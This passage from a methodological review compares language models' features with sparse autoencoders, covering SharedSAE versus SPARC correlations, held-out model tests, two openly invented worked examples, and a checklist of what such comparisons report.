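| SPARC | 0.937 | 0.000 |
| SharedSAE | 0.901 | 0.785 |
| Universal SAE | – | 0.000 |
| Separate SAEs, best match | – | 0.428 |

SPARC leads under joint selection, but SharedSAE leads by far when each model selects alone. However, SPARC's median of zero exaggerates the contrast. When selecting alone, Gemma used only 7,719 of SPARC's features, while OLMo used 31,097. For pairs that include Gemma, the median covers only features that both models use and lies between 0.74 and 0.77. For the other pairs, it also covers thousands of rare features that do not correspond, which bring it down to zero. SPARC therefore has a core of about 7,600 features that agree almost as well as SharedSAE's.

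Training time may also have contributed to SharedSAE's lead. SharedSAE trained for about 60 passes through the data, while the correlations for SPARC and the universal SAE come from versions trained for 8 and 32 passes, respectively. Selecting alone is clearly the better test, but the size of the lead is uncertain.

#### What the higher correlations mean

SharedSAE's median of 0.785 is 1.8 times the 0.428 for separate SAEs. Both figures describe the same four language models, so the increase comes from the method and cannot mean that the models are more alike than matching suggested. SharedSAE's median across different models is also slightly higher than the 0.770 for two separate SAEs trained on the same model, so a same-model ceiling from separate SAEs does not apply to a joint dictionary.

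Some of the increase comes from avoiding the disagreement between SAEs, and some from training the features to agree. One of Ognev and colleagues' smaller trials suggests how large the second effect is. Removing the cross-reconstruction term from the loss lowered the median correlation from 0.874 to 0.698, but hardly changed how well SharedSAE reconstructed each model. One term in the loss can therefore change the apparent similarity of the same four models by about 0.18.

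Counting how many models use each feature is even less informative. Ognev and colleagues convert these counts into an effective number of models, which is 4 if all four models use a feature equally often. SharedSAE's features scored about 3.9, but random pairings of features with similar frequency scored 3.65. Decoder norms provide no information, because training fixes every decoder direction at length 1.

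The dictionary does work well as a practical tool. When one model did the selecting alone, it explained 80.3% of the variance in the activations on average, compared with 83.1% for dedicated SAEs. Under the same conditions, SPARC reached 61.3% and the universal SAE 76.0%, both after the longest training. Replacing a model's activations with SharedSAE's reconstruction damaged its predictions only slightly more than replacing them with a dedicated SAE's.

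Ognev and colleagues report that one model's features explain 74.9% of the variance in another's activations. This figure is harder to interpret, because the target model's own activations influence the joint selection and determine the scale adjustment.

#### Labels and effects

A joint dictionary would save a lot of work if one description of a feature applied to every model. To test this, Ognev and colleagues labeled 90 features separately for each of four models, using that model's strongest activations and without seeing the other models' labels. For 88 features, all four labels described the same concept. But most of the 90 came from a list chosen partly for high correlations between models, so they are not typical.

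A second test used 100 features chosen only by how often they fire. A clarity score, from 0 to 1, rated how specific and unambiguous each description was. Only 17% of the descriptions reached 0.9 in at least one model. Those averaged 0.85 across all four models, so clear descriptions mostly transfer, but many features did not get a clear description, and the same was true for dedicated SAEs.

The evidence that a feature has similar effects in different models is weaker. Ognev and colleagues gave each feature an input score for how well it detects a pattern in the text, and an output score for how strongly it influences what the model writes. Between pairs of models, the average correlation was 0.52 for input scores and 0.48 for output scores. Both correlations are moderate, and the second shows only that features with strong effects in one model tend to have strong effects in another, even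 though the effects themselves could differ.

A more direct test was to strengthen a feature in each model and compare the 30 tokens whose probability scores rose most. The median overlap between models was 19%, compared with zero for mismatched features. This probably understates the agreement, because translations do not count as overlap. One feature for geological layers, for example, promoted English words in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen. Still, as with SAEs trained from different seeds, features that activate on the same inputs do not necessarily have the same effects.

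#### Does the training explain the agreement?

Ognev and colleagues judge sharing by three criteria: whether the models select the same features, whether their activation strengths correlate, and whether the features mean the same thing, which they assess using labels. They acknowledge that the training optimises the first two criteria, but their first answer is that it never directly optimises the third. This is a fair point, although labels come from the inputs that activate a feature most, and training the features to fire together also makes those inputs more alike.

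Ognev and colleagues also looked for agreement where joint selection has no direct influence. They compared the decoder directions alone using SVCCA, the whole-layer measure, and corresponding features scored 0.34, while shuffled pairs scored 0.17. They consider this weaker evidence than the agreement in selection. They also ran the dictionary on Wikipedia, which was not part of its training text, and the median correlation was still 0.72. The result therefore does not depend on one collection of text, but the encoders were still trained to agree.

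Ognev and colleagues' main answer to the objection is an experiment with held-out models. They trained SharedSAE on three of the models, froze the dictionary, and then trained only an encoder and decoder for the fourth. The fourth model could not have influenced which features the dictionary contained, so they say the objection does not apply to this test. Its median correlation with the others was still 0.785, averaged over the four choices of held-out model, and the reconstruction was 97.9% as good as a dedicated SAE's.

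The new encoder was trained using the features that the original models had selected for each token, so its training still pushed the new model towards agreement. The result shows that a linear encoder can learn to detect existing features in a new model's activations, but not that an SAE trained on that model alone would find the same ones. Ognev and colleagues also tried a simpler method, mapping Gemma's activations linearly into Qwen's and applying Qwen's encoder, and got a median correlation of 0.722. Most of the agreement therefore seems to follow from a linear relation between the models' activation spaces.

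A useful control would be to attach an untrained network to the frozen dictionary in the same way. This would measure how much correlation the text and the training procedure can produce when the new model has learned nothing.

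## A worked comparison, from raw score to defensible claim

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether language model A is more like model B or model C. This example and its numbers are invented. The dictionaries for A and B have 16,384 features each, while C's has 65,536. C is also the better model. At a correlation threshold of 0.7, 48% of A's features have a match in B and 57% have one in C. This gap of about 1,500 features doesn't by itself show that A resembles C more than B.

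### A difference that disappears

| Check | A to B | A to C | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 48% | 57% | C leads by 9 points. |
| Shuffled inputs | Under 1% | Under 1% | Both scores beat chance, but this doesn't help to choose between B and C. |
| 16,384 features for C as well | 48% | 50% | Most of C's lead came from having four times as many candidates. |
| Share of the same-model ceiling | 75% | 78% | Two SAEs trained on A agree at only 64%, so neither target could be expected to score close to 100%. |
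| Three SAE seeds | 48%, give or take 2 points | 50%, give or take 2 points | The gap is no larger than the variation between runs. |
| Checkpoint of C with the same loss as B | 48% | 47% | C has no lead when the two models perform equally well. |

The claim fails because dictionary size accounts for seven of the nine points and the other two are within the noise. If two points is the standard deviation between runs, the gap between two averages of three runs has a 95% margin of error of about 4.5 points. The true gap could therefore be anywhere from −2.5 to 6.5 points, so the researcher can't claim that B and C are equally similar to A either. This calculation treats the runs as independent, but both scores use the same dictionaries for A, so comparing B and C run by run might give a smaller margin.

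The drop from 50% to 47% is also within that margin, so we can't conclude that C's better performance accounted for three points. Dividing both scores by the same ceiling doesn't change their ranking, but it does change how we interpret their level. A second SAE trained on A itself would miss 36% of A's features, so a score of 48% doesn't mean that B lacks half of them.

The researcher can still make this claim: "With dictionaries of 16,384 features, about half of A's features have a match in B, and about half have a match in C. This is roughly three-quarters of the agreement between two SAEs trained on A. We found no reliable difference between B and C."

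The original 57% is also correct, but it describes C's larger dictionary. Someone who wants to reuse labels from A's features on C would do better with that dictionary, because it has counterparts for more of them. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) found that large dictionaries contain some features similar to those in smaller ones and some that the smaller ones lack. It concludes that the choice of size is subjective. The researcher could equally have trained a dictionary of 65,536 features on B. If B led at one size and C at the other, the researcher would have to state the size in any claim.

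Retraining C's dictionary should change only its size. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* shows why the number of active features per input should stay the same. It trained SAEs of many sizes on two text-embedding models, and about 70% of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in every larger one, up to 131,072. But some broad features, such as one for words beginning with "a", split up in medium-sized dictionaries and reappeared in the largest. This stopped when the smaller SAEs could use as many active features per input as the largest. If C's smaller SAE also had fewer active features, the drop from 57% to 50% would combine the effects of dictionary size and the number of active features.

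Together, these checks require eight dictionaries in addition to the original three. The shuffled inputs need no training, and the smaller dictionary for C needs only one SAE, so it makes sense to start with those. Here they would have removed most of the gap before the researcher trained the other dictionaries.

### A difference that remains

The second example is also invented. Models D and E are transformers, and F is a recurrent model. All three have 24 layers, the same tokenizer and the same training text. The researcher trains SAEs with 32,768 features on the middle layer of each, using the same text and settings. At a threshold of 0.7, 58% of D's features have a match in E and 41% have one in F.

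The researcher chose the layer, threshold and checks before seeing any scores, because someone who tries several layers and thresholds can usually find a combination that favours one model. Li set a good example by fixing the pass mark, two of the controls and three comparisons in advance, and labelling every analysis added later. As an easy check for errors in the code, Li also ran the matching on copies of each SAE with the features reordered and rescaled, and required it to recover the original order.

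| Check | D to E | D to F | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 58% | 41% | 17 |
| Shuffled documents | Under 1% | Under 1% | – |
| Dictionaries of 65,536 features | 60% | 44% | 16 |
| Threshold of 0.5 | 75% | 61% | 14 |
| Threshold of 0.9 | 33% | 19% | 14 |
| Search of all 24 layers | 69% | 54% | 15 |
| Opposite direction | 57% | 42% | 15 |
| Up to four target features combined | 64% | 49% | 15 |
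| Checkpoint of F with the same loss as E | 58% | 42% | 16 |
| E and F retrained from new seeds | 57% | 42% | 15 |

Three SAEs per model give nine scores for each target. The scores range from 56% to 60% for E and from 39% to 43% for F, with no overlap. Agreement between SAEs trained on the same model is 66% for D, 65% for E and 67% for F. F's features are therefore as reproducible as the others, so a poor SAE is unlikely to explain F's low score. As a share of D's 66% ceiling, E scores 88% and F scores 62%.

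Combining target features raises F's score by 8 points and E's by 6. F may split D's features slightly more often, but this explains only 2 of the 17 points.

These results support this claim: "D shares more features with E than with F. At the middle layer, 58% of D's features have a match in E with a correlation of at least 0.7, and 41% have one in F. For two SAEs trained on D, the figure is 66%. The gap between E and F was 14 to 17 points at every dictionary size and threshold we tried, and it remained when E and F had equal loss."

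The claim names three models because the researcher compared only those three. Retraining E and F makes it unlikely that one unusual training run caused the gap, but a claim about transformers and recurrent models in general would need several designs of each kind.

### What to report

To judge a comparison like this, readers need to know how the researcher ran it, including how many features were dead as well as the dictionary size. If a quarter of A's features were dead, a score of 48% of the dictionary would be 64% of the live features. The proportion of dead features can also change with dictionary size. *Med-SegLens* (2026), which used SAEs to compare models that outline structures in medical images, found a substantially higher proportion in larger dictionaries.

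Researchers should also report which live features the score covers, since Delisle and Tan found that the most important ones can match much worse than the rest. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance in the activations, but almost all of that variance lay along one direction. The SAEs left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Researchers who use reconstruction to show that their SAEs are equally good should therefore give a figure that excludes the dominant direction.

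Both the inputs used to train the SAEs and those used for matching need describing. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* trained SAEs of equal size on five selections of text, and only 26% to 59% of their features matched between selections, even though the SAEs in each comparison were for the same embedding model. If the SAEs for B and C had been trained on different text, that alone could easily have produced a gap of nine points.

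Testing a few extra threshold values is usually enough. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compared several types of SAE over a range of thresholds. A stricter threshold left fewer stable features in every type, but the ranking of the types stayed the same. A ranking that holds across thresholds is much more convincing than one that holds only at 0.7.

A report should describe the null as well as give its score. You et al., for example, used 500 shuffles for each pair of models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) instead recommends a null based on randomised models. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* included such a control, and the share of stable features collapsed in SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights.

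Researchers who test many pairs of models should also report how many they tested. Gröger and colleagues tested 204 pairs and corrected for the number of tests. Without a correction, about ten of 204 unrelated pairs would pass at the 0.05 level by chance.

The ceiling has to use the same measure as the score. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report agreement of about 0.80 across training runs for TopK SAEs on a language model. That figure is an average cosine similarity, so it can't be compared directly with the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found for Pythia-160M, which is the fraction of features shared.

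Barez and colleagues suggest averaging the agreement over every pair of seeds, in both directions, which gives six scores for three SAEs. The range of those scores is worth reporting too. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that unstable single estimates can create unjustified confidence in a model's safety.

The following table lists what to state and what could go wrong unnoticed without it.

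| Item | What to state | Error that its absence hides |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary sizes and live counts | Total and live features in each dictionary, and the number active per input | A larger dictionary makes its model look more similar, or dead features make the models look less similar |
| Inputs | The data for training the SAEs and for matching, with the number of independent documents or images | Differences in SAE training data look like differences between models, or rare features match by luck |
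| Layers searched | Which layers, and how many in each target | A deeper model scores higher because it offers more candidates |
| Direction | Which model is the source, the score in the opposite direction, and the pairing rule | Readers take a one-way score for mutual similarity, or many features share one partner |
| Threshold | The value, when the researcher chose it, and the scores at a few others | The ranking holds at only one cut-off |
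| Null | What the researcher shuffled or randomised, how many times, and the resulting score | The match comes from luck, or from the inputs and not from anything the models learned |
| Ceiling | Agreement between SAEs on each model, with the same measure and settings | Unreliable dictionaries look like differences between models |
| Seeds | The number of SAEs and training runs per model, and the range of scores | The gap is smaller than the variation between runs |
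| Model performance | Each model's loss or accuracy on relevant inputs, and the score at equal performance | A better model looks like a more similar one |
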